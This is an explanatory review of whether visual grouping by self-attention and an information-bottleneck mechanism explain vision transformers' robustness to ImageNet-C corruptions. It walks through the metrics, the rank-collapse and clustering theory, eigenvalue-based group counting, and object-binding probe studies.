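# Visual grouping and the information bottleneck as explanations of vision transformer robustness to image corruption

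## Corrupted images, self-attention and the grouping claim

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Researchers usually train and compare classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of these photographs are reasonably clean, but those taken in everyday use can be noisy from low light, blurred by camera movement, or obscured by fog and snow. Corruption robustness is how well a classifier trained on ordinary images keeps its accuracy on degraded ones.

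For most of the 2010s, the leading image classifiers were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. Vision transformers, which use an operation called self-attention borrowed from language processing, often lose less accuracy than convolutional networks when images are corrupted. In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) proposed that this is because self-attention groups the parts of an image, which filters out the corruption. They also built a family of models based on this idea, called Fully Attentional Networks (FAN).

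### How researchers score robustness

The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, drawn from four families: noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as pixelation or JPEG compression. Each corruption comes at five severities, so every photograph has 75 degraded versions. Networks should not be trained on these corruptions.

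The test concerns average damage rather than adversarial robustness, which is about the worst small change an attacker can tailor to a particular network.

Some corruptions are harder than others, and fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's error by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. For a network f and a corruption c, with E for the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

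CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

where the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by construction, and lower is better. Zhou and colleagues prefer a simpler quantity, retention: accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

Take a cut-down test with two corruptions. Averaged over severities, AlexNet mislabels 80% of the foggy images and 90% of the noisy ones, and a newer network mislabels 40% and 63%. The newer network's corruption errors are 40/80 = 50% and 63/90 = 70%, so its mCE is 60. Its accuracy is 60% in fog and 37% in noise, or 48.5% on average. If it labels 75% of clean images correctly, its retention is 48.5/75, about 65%. (An mCE of 60 does not mean that the network is wrong on 60% of the images. Here it is wrong on 51.5%.)

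Retention can mislead when networks differ in clean accuracy. A network with 50% accuracy on clean images and 45% on corrupted ones retains 90% of its accuracy. Another with 80% and 60% retains only 75%, yet it labels a third more corrupted images correctly. The second network would be the better choice for a foggy road, though the first might be more relevant to whether a design resists corruption as such.

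Hendrycks and Dietterich noticed the same tension and defined a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error before dividing. mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network. Judging by relative mCE, however, robustness itself had, if anything, declined, and most of the apparent progress came from better accuracy in general.

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) points out that fifteen synthetic corruptions also leave out much of what happens to real images. It lists several successor benchmarks, including one that adds ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the originals and another that uses the scene's three-dimensional geometry to make fog and blur more realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested classification on the original set.

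### Patches, tokens and self-attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. A common setting is a 224 × 224 pixel image with patches 16 pixels wide, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network encodes each patch as a vector of d numbers, called a token. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in the small models relevant here. In each block, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token separately.

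Let X be the table whose n columns are the tokens. Three learned matrices turn it into queries Q = W_Q X, keys K = W_K X and values V = W_V X. Apart from a final linear map, self-attention computes

Zᵀ = softmax(QᵀK / √d) Vᵀ

where Z holds the new tokens and the raised T swaps rows and columns. (With tokens as rows, as many textbooks have them, the same formula reads softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.) The product QᵀK contains one number for every pair of tokens, which is large when the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √d keeps these scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total of its row, so that the weights in a row are positive and add up to one. Each new token is thus a weighted average of the values of all the tokens in the image.

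Suppose a token from a dog's ear has a scaled score of 2 with itself, 2 with a token from the dog's back and 0 with a token of sky. Since e² is about 7.4 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The new ear token is close to the average of ear and back, with little sky in it. If noise has disturbed the two dog tokens in different ways, averaging cancels some of it. This example captures most of the intuitive appeal of the grouping explanation. Real transformers run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

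A convolution also computes weighted sums, but over a small window that slides across the image:

zᵢ = Σ_δ W_δ xᵢ₊_δ

Here δ runs over the positions in the window, for example a 3 by 3 square. The weight W_δ depends only on a neighbour's position relative to i, so after training it is the same at every position i and for every image. At the edge of the ear, a convolution combines ear and sky with the same weights it uses inside the ear. It needs many layers to connect distant parts of the image. Self-attention computes new weights for each image and can link two patches at opposite corners in one layer.

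### Matching the training recipes

Four networks recur in this literature. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of similar size on ImageNet-C, after retraining ResNet-50 with a modern recipe.

| Model | Design | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional network, the usual point of reference | 25M | 79.0% | 50.6% | 64.1% |
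| DeiT-S | Small vision transformer with self-attention across the whole image | 22M | 79.9% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| Swin-T | Transformer that confines self-attention to local windows | 28M | 81.3% | 55.4% | 68.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional network from 2022, with no self-attention | 29M | 82.1% | 59.1% | 72.0% |

Early comparisons were less even. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier work had compared ResNet-50 with a transformer that had 86 million parameters. The models had also been trained with different data, different numbers of passes through the data and different augmentation (random distortion of training images).

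Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S for 100 epochs each, and both reached about 77% accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet-C, DeiT-S scored 48.0 and ResNet-50 scored 57.9, where lower is better. Bai and colleagues call these figures mCE, but they are probably plain average error, since Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50, so the two scores can safely be compared only with each other.

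Next they trained ResNet-50 with the transformer's recipe. The full recipe helped little (55.6). On their own, a smoother learning-rate schedule improved the result by one point and the transformer's optimizer worsened it by more than two. The best combination kept the old optimizer and added two augmentations, RandAugment, which distorts the training images, and Mixup, which blends them. It reached 52.3, still 4.3 points behind DeiT-S.

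Bai and colleagues conclude that the recipe is not the key to the gap. That seems too strong for ImageNet-C, where the best recipe closed 5.6 of the 9.9 points, more than half, although it lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about a point. Their numbers do support the claim that a sizeable part of the gap has some other source.

The remaining gap was hard to close. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate the outputs of DeiT-S scored 54.2, while its teacher scored 48.0. A DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 that scored 55.6 reached 49.3. With training three times as long, DeiT-S scored 42.8, and ResNet-101, a convolutional network with about twice the parameters and similar clean accuracy, scored 45.8. On adversarial attacks, the transformer's advantage disappeared once ResNet-50 was given suitable parts of its design and training, so whatever protects transformers from fog and noise is not a general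 robustness.

Bai and colleagues credit the "self-attention-like" architecture. But their experiments compare whole architectures, and ResNet-50 and DeiT-S also differ in how they divide the input, in their activation functions and in how their layers are arranged. A hybrid that fed the output of a small ResNet into transformer blocks beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on unusually difficult photographs and by 2.5 on images stripped of their normal texture. The hybrid used whole transformer blocks, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of self-attention either.

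ConvNeXt is built from standard convolutional modules, yet it competed with transformers in both accuracy and robustness. Zhou and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea that self-attention was responsible for transformers' robustness, and replied that DeiT-S is more robust with 24% fewer parameters. DeiT-S does have higher retention, by 0.7 points, but ConvNeXt-T labels more of the corrupted images correctly. ConvNeXt-T also has a lower mCE (53.2 or 54.8 in different tables of their paper, against 56.2 for their small transformer).

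Swin-T has self-attention but does worse than ConvNeXt-T on all of these measures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a local window may contain nothing important, yet the softmax must still give some token in it more weight than others. If they are right, the benefit comes from self-attention across the whole image, not from self-attention in general.

### ImageNet-C scores since 2022

The largest FAN model reached an mCE of 35.8 after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, which Zhou and colleagues reported as the best result for a supervised network. Newer models have far surpassed that. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters that learns from unlabelled web images. With its weights frozen and only a linear classifier trained on top, the network scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C (lower is better, and the metric is presumably mCE). This was the best result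 in a comparison that also included Perception Encoder (22.7), DINOv2 (24.1) and SigLIP 2 (30.0).

Model size alone does not explain the ranking. EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, scored 33.0, well behind the much smaller DINOv2. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that corruption robustness does not necessarily grow with model or data size. The comparison includes only vision transformers, so it does not show how attention compares with convolution.

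These scores also no longer measure quite what they did in 2019. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a large web-collected training set and easily found images with the kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression that ImageNet-C contains. A network trained on such data has already seen corruptions like those in the test. This exposure probably doesn't fully explain the networks' robustness, because the best models matched or beat the best human observers on six new distortions that Li and colleagues designed to be rare even on the web.

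Convolutional networks of ordinary size have improved less. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) list ResNet-50 at 76.7 with its original training and 66.5 with a modern recipe. They list ConvNeXt-Base at 53.6, and at 50.7 with their own method, which favours filters whose output changes little under corruption. Zhou and colleagues had reported 46.8 for ConvNeXt-Base, at nearly the same clean accuracy. The gap between 53.6 and 46.8, for nominally the same network, is larger than many of the effects in dispute, so comparisons within a single paper are more trustworthy than comparisons across papers.

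### The claim in four links

None of the newer scores explains why the small transformers of 2021 beat ResNet-50 by more than their training recipe can account for. The explanation of Zhou and colleagues is a chain with four links:

1. **Self-attention groups tokens.** As the tokens pass through the blocks, those from the same region or object become similar to each other and different from the rest.
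2. **Grouping is an information bottleneck.** An information bottleneck keeps as little as possible about its input while keeping what predicts some chosen variable. Here the input is the noisy image and the chosen variable is its clean version. Zhou and colleagues argue that, under what they describe as mild assumptions, self-attention has the form of one step in an iterative solution of this problem.
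3. **The bottleneck removes nuisances.** A nuisance, such as noise or fog, changes the image without changing the right label. A representation that keeps only what predicts the clean image should lose it.
4. **This is why transformers are robust.** The filtering, and not some other feature of the architecture or the training, produces the higher accuracy on corrupted images.

Each link can fail independently of the others. Tokens might cluster without compressing anything in the information-theoretic sense. A compressed representation might discard the dog and preserve the fog, because a large, even haze is easy to group. A transformer could also group, compress and filter, but be accurate for some other reason. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, attributes the robustness of transformers largely to a shape bias, a tendency to rely on outlines more than on texture. It also finds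 many of the early comparisons unfair.

Zhou and colleagues are more confident in their conclusion than in their abstract. In the abstract, they write that self-attention "may promote robustness" through better intermediate representations. In the conclusion, they write that they have "verified" self-attention as a contributor. Their main observation is a correlation between increasing clustering and a shrinking effect of input noise over the middle blocks.

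## How self-attention draws tokens into groups

The grouping claim is easiest to follow in a simplified form of self-attention, where every token is a vector of length one, the queries, keys and values all equal the tokens, and the rest of the block is left out. Each step replaces every token with a weighted average of all the tokens, rescaled to length one. The largest weights go to tokens that point in nearly the same direction as the one being replaced.

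For example, four such tokens could lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 30°, 90° and 120°. The first two might come from a dog and the last two from the sky. If we multiply each similarity by 5 before the softmax, the token at 0° gives weight 0.66 to itself, 0.34 to its neighbour at 30° and less than 0.01 to the two sky tokens together. It moves to about 10°, while its neighbour moves to 23°. Further steps give the following:

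| Steps | Angle within each pair | Angle between the centres of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30° | 90° |
| 1 | 13° | 87° |
| 2 | 1.5° | 85° |
| 10 | 0° | 70° |
| 17 | 0° | 0° |

The tokens within each pair become similar almost at once. The dog and sky pairs also move toward each other, because the softmax always leaves a little weight on the other pair, and they move faster as they get closer. By step 17 the dog and sky tokens are the same vector, so the attention that forms the groups also eventually merges them if nothing intervenes.

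Groups last longer when they are better separated. If a token's attention scores are 2 points higher with members of its own group than with outsiders, it gives each member about 7 times the weight of an outsider. With a 6-point difference, it gives each member about 400 times the weight. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) reports more generally that when similarity within clusters exceeds similarity between them by a fixed margin, attention between clusters shrinks exponentially as the number of vector dimensions grows.

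The procedure closely resembles mean shift, an older clustering algorithm that repeatedly moves each point to a weighted average of its neighbours. Mean shift doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. *FLSL* (2023) shows that the mean-shift update has the form of self-attention.

In a real transformer, similar tokens need not attend to each other. The learned matrices W_Q and W_K determine which queries match which keys, so the query from a dog's ear could just as well match the key from its collar. *Grounding Everything* (2023) uses the same matrix for queries and keys, so the attention weights depend only on similarity. In a demonstration on 20 vectors, repeated steps of this attention produced clusters. More steps, or a higher temperature (which makes the weights more even), produced fewer, larger clusters. This is good evidence for the grouping mechanism, but only in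 this modified form of attention.

### Residual connections, MLP layers and rank collapse

A transformer block adds the output of self-attention to the old token instead of replacing the token with that output. This is called a residual connection, or skip connection, and the MLP that follows has one too. Residual connections and MLPs both affect whether the groups persist.

In *Attention is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied what happens without them. Let res(X) be what remains of the table of tokens X after subtracting from every token the one vector that fits them all best. If all tokens are identical, nothing remains. For a network of L layers with H heads each, they derived the bound

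‖res(X_L)‖ ≤ (4βH/√d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X₀)‖^(3^L)

where β limits the size of the weight matrices, d is the length of the queries and keys, and ‖·‖ measures the size of a table. Suppose the first factor equals 1 and the remainder starts at 0.5. The bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. Collapse is this fast because it feeds itself: the more alike the tokens are, the more even the attention weights become, and the more thoroughly the next layer mixes them.

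Researchers call the end state rank collapse because a single vector then describes the whole table. Over-smoothing is a looser term for tokens becoming too similar. The overview *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that local or sparse attention slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

Residual connections can stop tokens from converging. Dong and colleagues point out that they open a path through the network that bypasses every attention layer and carries the original token to the end. With these connections, infinitely many weight settings keep the differences between tokens from ever shrinking, the simplest being one that switches attention off. The existence of such settings doesn't show that trained networks use them.

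MLPs help less. They slow the collapse by stretching the differences between tokens, but Dong and colleagues note that this stretching also makes the network more sensitive to disturbances in its input. This is a small problem for the grouping explanation, since a component that helps keep groups apart may also amplify noise.

Other work supports the importance of the residual connection. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) trained tiny vision transformers without residual connections around attention on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Accuracy fell from 64% with two layers to 57% with four, 49% with eight and 10% with twelve, which is chance level. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes how the collapse returns when the residual connection is weak enough. Training doesn't then undo it, because the gradient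 that would sharpen attention vanishes.

Researchers disagree more about whether ordinary transformers over-smooth. In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved that repeated multiplication by a softmax attention matrix leaves only the average of the tokens, whatever the queries and keys. They argued that residual connections and MLPs only delay this. In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) analysed a simplified transformer with a residual connection and found instead that whether it over-smooths depends on the learned value and projection weights.

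In a simple case, attention adds h times the weighted average of the tokens to each token. Each layer then multiplies the part that all tokens share by 1 + h. If averaging alone would shrink a difference between tokens to a fifth, the layer multiplies that difference by 1 + h/5, because the residual connection keeps the original tokens. For h = 0.5 the factors are 1.5 and 1.1, so the difference shrinks relative to the shared part. For h = −0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.9, so the difference eventually outweighs the shared part.

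Dovonon and colleagues found that tokens grew more alike with depth in four transformers trained on ImageNet, although the tokens kept a fairly high rank in the 12-layer models. In a small transformer trained on CIFAR, the tokens grew less alike with depth.

Park and Kim (2022) measured how the variance of features across the image changes through a vision transformer in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*. Attention layers tended to reduce the variance, MLPs increased it, and overall it tended to rise with depth. The token vectors could still be turning towards a common direction, because variance also rises when they get longer. But the idea that attention steadily pulls tokens together is too simple to describe a whole network.

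### Clusters that last for a while

The grouping explanation needs tokens to form several distinct groups, a state between remaining separate and collapsing completely. A line of mathematical work studies this state by treating tokens as particles and network depth as time.

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, kept the residual connection and let each token move according to

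dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j and V is the value matrix. If V leaves vectors unchanged, and the query and key matrices satisfy a positivity condition, the rescaled tokens almost always settle on the corners of a polytope, a many-sided solid. It has far fewer corners than there are tokens. If V reverses vectors, they all shrink to zero instead. So attention with a residual connection can produce several clusters where Dong and colleagues had found one. The model has a single head, no MLP, the same weights in every layer and unlimited depth.

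Normalisation changes where the tokens end up. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) kept the tokens at length one, roughly as the normalisation layers of real transformers do. The tokens quickly formed a few clusters, which then merged slowly, pair by pair, into a single point, as in the four-token example. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) proves that such long-lived intermediate clusters occur.

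A network with 12 blocks might well stop during the long middle phase, with its groups intact. The theory can't settle whether it does, as that depends on the trained weights and on parts that the model omits. Later papers restore some of them:

- *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) finds that random value matrices are enough to prevent convergence to a single cluster.
- *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) adds trained MLPs. Tokens cluster early and stay clustered through most of the middle layers. In the last layers the MLPs can drive them out again, in a direction that reduces the training loss.

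Measurements of token similarity in trained vision transformers don't agree well. Masumura and Taki examined a ViT-B, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100. In every layer they showed, the most common cosine similarity between tokens was 1.0, which means the tokens point in exactly the same direction. They call this partial rank collapse because many tokens coincide, but not all. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) found that the average similarity in a ViT-B trained on ImageNet stayed low at every depth. The two studies used different datasets and training. They also reported different statistics, and similarities can peak at 1.0 while their average is low.

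Zhang and Papyan also found that more smoothing can be useful. They changed some attention heads to compute the difference between a token and its weighted average, which lets the network pull tokens towards that average directly. Changing three of the twelve heads raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 81.5% to 82.7%. Changing all twelve smoothed the tokens more but raised accuracy less, to 82.3%. An image classifier needs only one label per image, so it may tolerate losing detail. It may even benefit when tokens become alike without forming separate groups.

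### Counting groups with eigenvalues

Zhou and colleagues looked for groups using spectral clustering, which finds clusters from the eigenvectors of an affinity matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor.

Consider four tokens of length one, three of them identical and the fourth at right angles to them. With the dot product as the measure of similarity, the affinity matrix is

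| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Token 2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Token 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Token 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The list (1, 1, 1, 0) comes out as (3, 3, 3, 0), so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The list (0, 0, 0, 1) comes out unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. The lists (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −2, 0) both become zero, so their eigenvalues are 0. The two nonzero eigenvalues correspond to the two groups. Each equals the size of its group, and its eigenvector marks the group's members. Spectral clustering uses the entries of the leading eigenvectors as new coordinates for the tokens, then groups the tokens by applying a simple clustering algorithm to those coordinates.

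Real groups are less tidy. If similarity is 0.8 inside the group of three and 0.1 between the groups, the eigenvalues become 2.62, 0.98, 0.20 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.5 still gives two groups, but a threshold of 0.1 gives four and a threshold of 1 gives one. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) notes that a related method, which looks for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, works well for clearly separated clusters but becomes ambiguous when they are noisy or overlap. Zhou and colleagues cite *Self-Tuning Spectral Clustering* (Zelnik-manor and Perona, 2004) for their count, but the method in that paper infers the number of groups from the structure of the eigenvectors.

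Even a well-chosen threshold can mislead. The following cases all use a threshold of 0.5.

| Four tokens | Eigenvalues | Count above 0.5 | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at right angles to each other | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Three identical, one at right angles | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with every token half as long | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All identical | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical, two pointing the opposite way | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
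| In a plane, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | No clear groups |

With dot products, the count measures how many directions the tokens substantially occupy. This equals the number of groups only when the groups are tight and roughly at right angles to each other, and their vectors are not too short.

The most serious problem is that the count falls both when tokens form useful groups and when they undergo rank collapse. It drops from 4 for unrelated tokens to 2 for grouped tokens and 1 for identical tokens. To distinguish useful grouping from collapse, one would have to check that similarity rises within regions but stays low between them.

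### The Gaussian noise experiment

Zhou and colleagues fed pure Gaussian noise (mean 0, variance 1) to three networks: ViT-S (a small vision transformer), FAN-S (their own model of similar size) and ResNet-50. Across the layers, they counted the eigenvalues of the affinity matrix Sᵢⱼ = zᵢ · zⱼ above a threshold ε, whose value they do not give. They also tracked the normalised feature norm, the overall size of the feature vectors, to measure how much of the noise remained.

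| Network | Eigenvalues | Size of the noise response |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | More fall below the threshold as depth increases | Falls rapidly, together with the number of large eigenvalues |
| FAN-S | Same trend, more pronounced | Same trend, more pronounced |
| ResNet-50 | Not reported | Falls when the network reduces resolution, levels off across ordinary convolution blocks, and falls less overall |

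Zhou and colleagues call the joint decline over the middle blocks a "symbiosis" of grouping and robustness. Their pictures of clusters on real images don't directly validate the counts, because for the pictures they calculate affinities differently, applying a softmax to the tokens first.

The experiment measured the response to pure noise, not how corruption changes the features of a photograph. Measuring that change would require feeding a network clean and foggy versions of the same image and comparing the tokens block by block. The response to pure noise is a poor substitute because attention is nonlinear, so the attention weights for a noisy image of a dog are not the sum of those for the clean image and those for the noise. A smaller noise response also doesn't necessarily make the dog easier to recognise, since a layer could halve the dog's contribution along with the noise.

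Pure noise also contains no objects or regions. When its tokens become similar, there is no dog for them to gather around, and the falling count looks more like smoothing or partial collapse than like the separation of an object from its background. (Whether groups on real photographs match objects is a separate matter.)

The two curves might be linked by arithmetic. The affinity is a plain dot product, so halving the length of every token divides every eigenvalue by four. If Zhou and colleagues used the formula as written, with a fixed threshold, the count could fall simply because the features shrank. Rescaling all tokens to the same length before counting would rule this out, but they don't mention doing so.

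The remaining evidence is that two quantities decline together across a dozen or so blocks. Many quantities change steadily with depth in a neural network, and any two of them will correlate. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the strength of grouping while holding the rest of the network fixed, so the curves cannot show that grouping caused the decay. The comparison with ResNet-50 doesn't isolate grouping either, because the networks differ in many other ways and there is no eigenvalue count for ResNet-50.

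Plain averaging would also produce the decay. If attention spreads its weight evenly over 196 independent random vectors of equal typical length, it forms no groups, but the average is still about 14 times shorter than each vector. In a real block, residual connections weaken this effect by adding the old token back.

The same prediction follows if attention acts as a low-pass filter, which removes rapid variation across the image and keeps slow variation. Park and Kim found that most attention layers in a vision transformer act this way, and that the transformer withstood high-frequency noise much better than a ResNet but was vulnerable to low-frequency noise. Gaussian noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, so much of it is high-frequency, and a low-pass filter would remove that part whether or not any tokens form groups.

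## What the groups contain and which models form them

Other researchers have examined what the groups contain when the input is a real image rather than pure noise, but they use "grouping" in three senses.

Similarity grouping puts patches together when they look alike. In a photograph of a black-and-white dog in front of a white fence, it groups the white fur with the fence and keeps the black fur separate. Object grouping, also called object binding, puts the black and white fur together and leaves the fence out.

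Gestalt organization depends on how parts are arranged across the image. The name comes from the school of psychology that studied how people see wholes instead of separate pieces. In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs, each missing a wedge, are placed so that people see a white triangle with no drawn outline. The patches just inside and just outside the triangle's edges contain the same white pixels, so only the layout can separate them.

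Any of these could average out some noise. Only object grouping would reliably keep the dog apart from a fence of the same colour.

### Similar colours, shapes and sizes

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue for the first sense in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*. They equate the pull between similar tokens with relaxation labelling, a method from the 1970s that adjusts the interpretation of each part of an image to fit the parts around it.

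The learned query and key matrices complicate this argument. Pan, Philip and colleagues analysed the product of those matrices in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* and found that, in many vision transformers, early layers attend more to similar tokens, while late layers attend increasingly to dissimilar ones. The shift is clearest in networks trained to classify, which include those in the robustness dispute.

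Mehrani and Tsotsos tested eleven pretrained networks on images containing four rows of simple figures. Alternate rows formed two groups that differed in one feature: hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. For each channel of the attention output, they averaged the values over each group of figures (A₁ and A₂) and over the background (A_b), then computed

grouping index = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

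attention ratio = max(A₁, A₂) / A_b

If a channel averages 0.8 on red figures, 0.2 on blue ones and 0.4 on the background, its grouping index is 0.6 and its attention ratio is 2.

In ViT-B, the mean grouping index exceeded 0.2 in every block for every feature, and for hue it exceeded 0.6 in the first block. The attention ratio stayed above 1 but fell steeply with depth, so the figures and the background became harder to tell apart. Swin, which uses local windows, and CvT, which combines attention and convolution, had fairly low ratios throughout.

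The grouping index is weaker evidence than it looks, because a channel that only detects red would score 0.6 in the example without making any two tokens more alike. A convolutional filter can also detect red, and the eleven networks did not include a purely convolutional network for comparison. The falling attention ratio is more informative because it fits the gradual merging of groups that simplified models of attention predict.

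A second experiment tested whether attention picks out the odd item in a display, as human attention does. On grids of simple figures, maps made from the attention output mostly did no better than chance at locating the odd figure. On photographs, nearly all networks gave more weight to the surrounding objects than to the odd one. Mehrani and Tsotsos conclude that these networks perform a narrow kind of perceptual grouping, based on similarity.

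They also suggest that interactions between positions explain why transformers are robust, because such interactions are known to counteract noise and ambiguity. This is close to Zhou and colleagues' idea, but it remains a suggestion because neither experiment used corrupted images.

### Decoding whether two patches share an object

For object grouping, the most direct evidence comes from Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* They used a probe, a small classifier trained on the tokens of a network that itself stays fixed. For two tokens x and y, their main probe computes

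P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability. The probe learns W and b from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table gives the accuracy at each network's best layer. The last column is the share of that baseline's errors which the probe eliminates.

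| Network | Training task | Accuracy | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Match a teacher network's output for another view of the same image | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised ViT-L | Predict ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Match images with their captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE ViT-L | Reconstruct hidden patches (masked autoencoding, or MAE) | 76.3% | 14% |

All four are vision transformers of about the same size, so self-attention alone doesn't guarantee a strong object signal. A much cruder rule, which applies a single threshold to the distance between two patch embeddings, reached 77.2%, slightly better than the full probe on MAE.

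The form of the probe affects what the scores mean. A linear probe, which scores the two tokens separately and adds the results, did worse, as one would expect when the answer depends on whether the tokens match. The full probe also beat plain cosine similarity. Its matrix W can pick out a few directions that carry object membership and ignore the rest of the vector. A network can therefore encode which patches share an object without the tokens as a whole becoming similar, which is what the grouping explanation requires. (The size of this advantage is uncertain. As printed, the formula for the similarity baseline has a minus sign that would make similar tokens less likely to count as one object.)

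Li, Salehi and colleagues also applied the probe to an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe linked similar surfaces in early layers of DINOv2-Large, patches of the same object in middle layers, and all the red cars in late layers. So one network can group by appearance, then by object, then by class. Grouping by class may not discard anything a classifier needs to label an image "car".

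Attention is only weakly correlated with the object signal. In two examples from middle layers, the probe's scores had correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 with the next layer's attention weights.

To test whether the network uses the signal, they isolated the part of each token that the probe reads at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They shuffled this part among the image's patches or replaced it with its average over the true object, and retrained a simple segmentation layer after each change. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, while instance segmentation also separates objects of the same class. The scores for both tasks measure the overlap between predicted and true regions.

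| Change to the object signal | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% |
| Half shuffled | 41.0% | 31.4% |
| All shuffled | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Replaced with the true object's average | 43.6% | 37.0% |

Shuffling reduced performance more on instance segmentation, and the full replacement improved only instance segmentation. This is expected if the signal helps tell objects apart. Shuffling also raised DINO's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675.

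However, the shuffled part may contain other useful information, such as position or class. Shuffling an unrelated part of the same size would help show whether the effect comes from object membership or from this other information. Li, Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clean split between object membership and other features, and have not established a causal link between object binding and performance on other tasks. They tested only segmentation, whereas ImageNet-C measures classification.

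### Object grouping fades with distance

Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes on DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large and measured how often they linked two patches of one object at different distances. For objects covering at least 64 patches, an early layer of DINOv3 gave these results:

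| Distance in patches | 0–3 | 3–6 | 6–10 | 10–15 | 15–22 | 22–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a link | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Smaller objects gave nearly the same values at the same distances, so the decline depends mainly on distance and not on size. Singal fits it with

P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance, λ sets how fast the link weakens, and c is the level that remains at long range. On COCO, another collection of annotated photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The part that depends on distance therefore shrinks to 37% of its value every 5.5 patches. CLIP gave a similar curve. In MAE the object signal was close to chance, so there was no decline to measure.

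The decline appeared with three types of probe, but its size varied between them, from 0.19 to 0.44 in DINOv3, so the exact value of λ means little.

Singal interprets the long-range level c as grouping by class. In support, the probes confused two objects of the same class 12 to 13 points more often than two objects of different classes. The difference was only 5 to 6 points with plain cosine similarity. However, a level near 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe links equally distant patches that belong to different objects.

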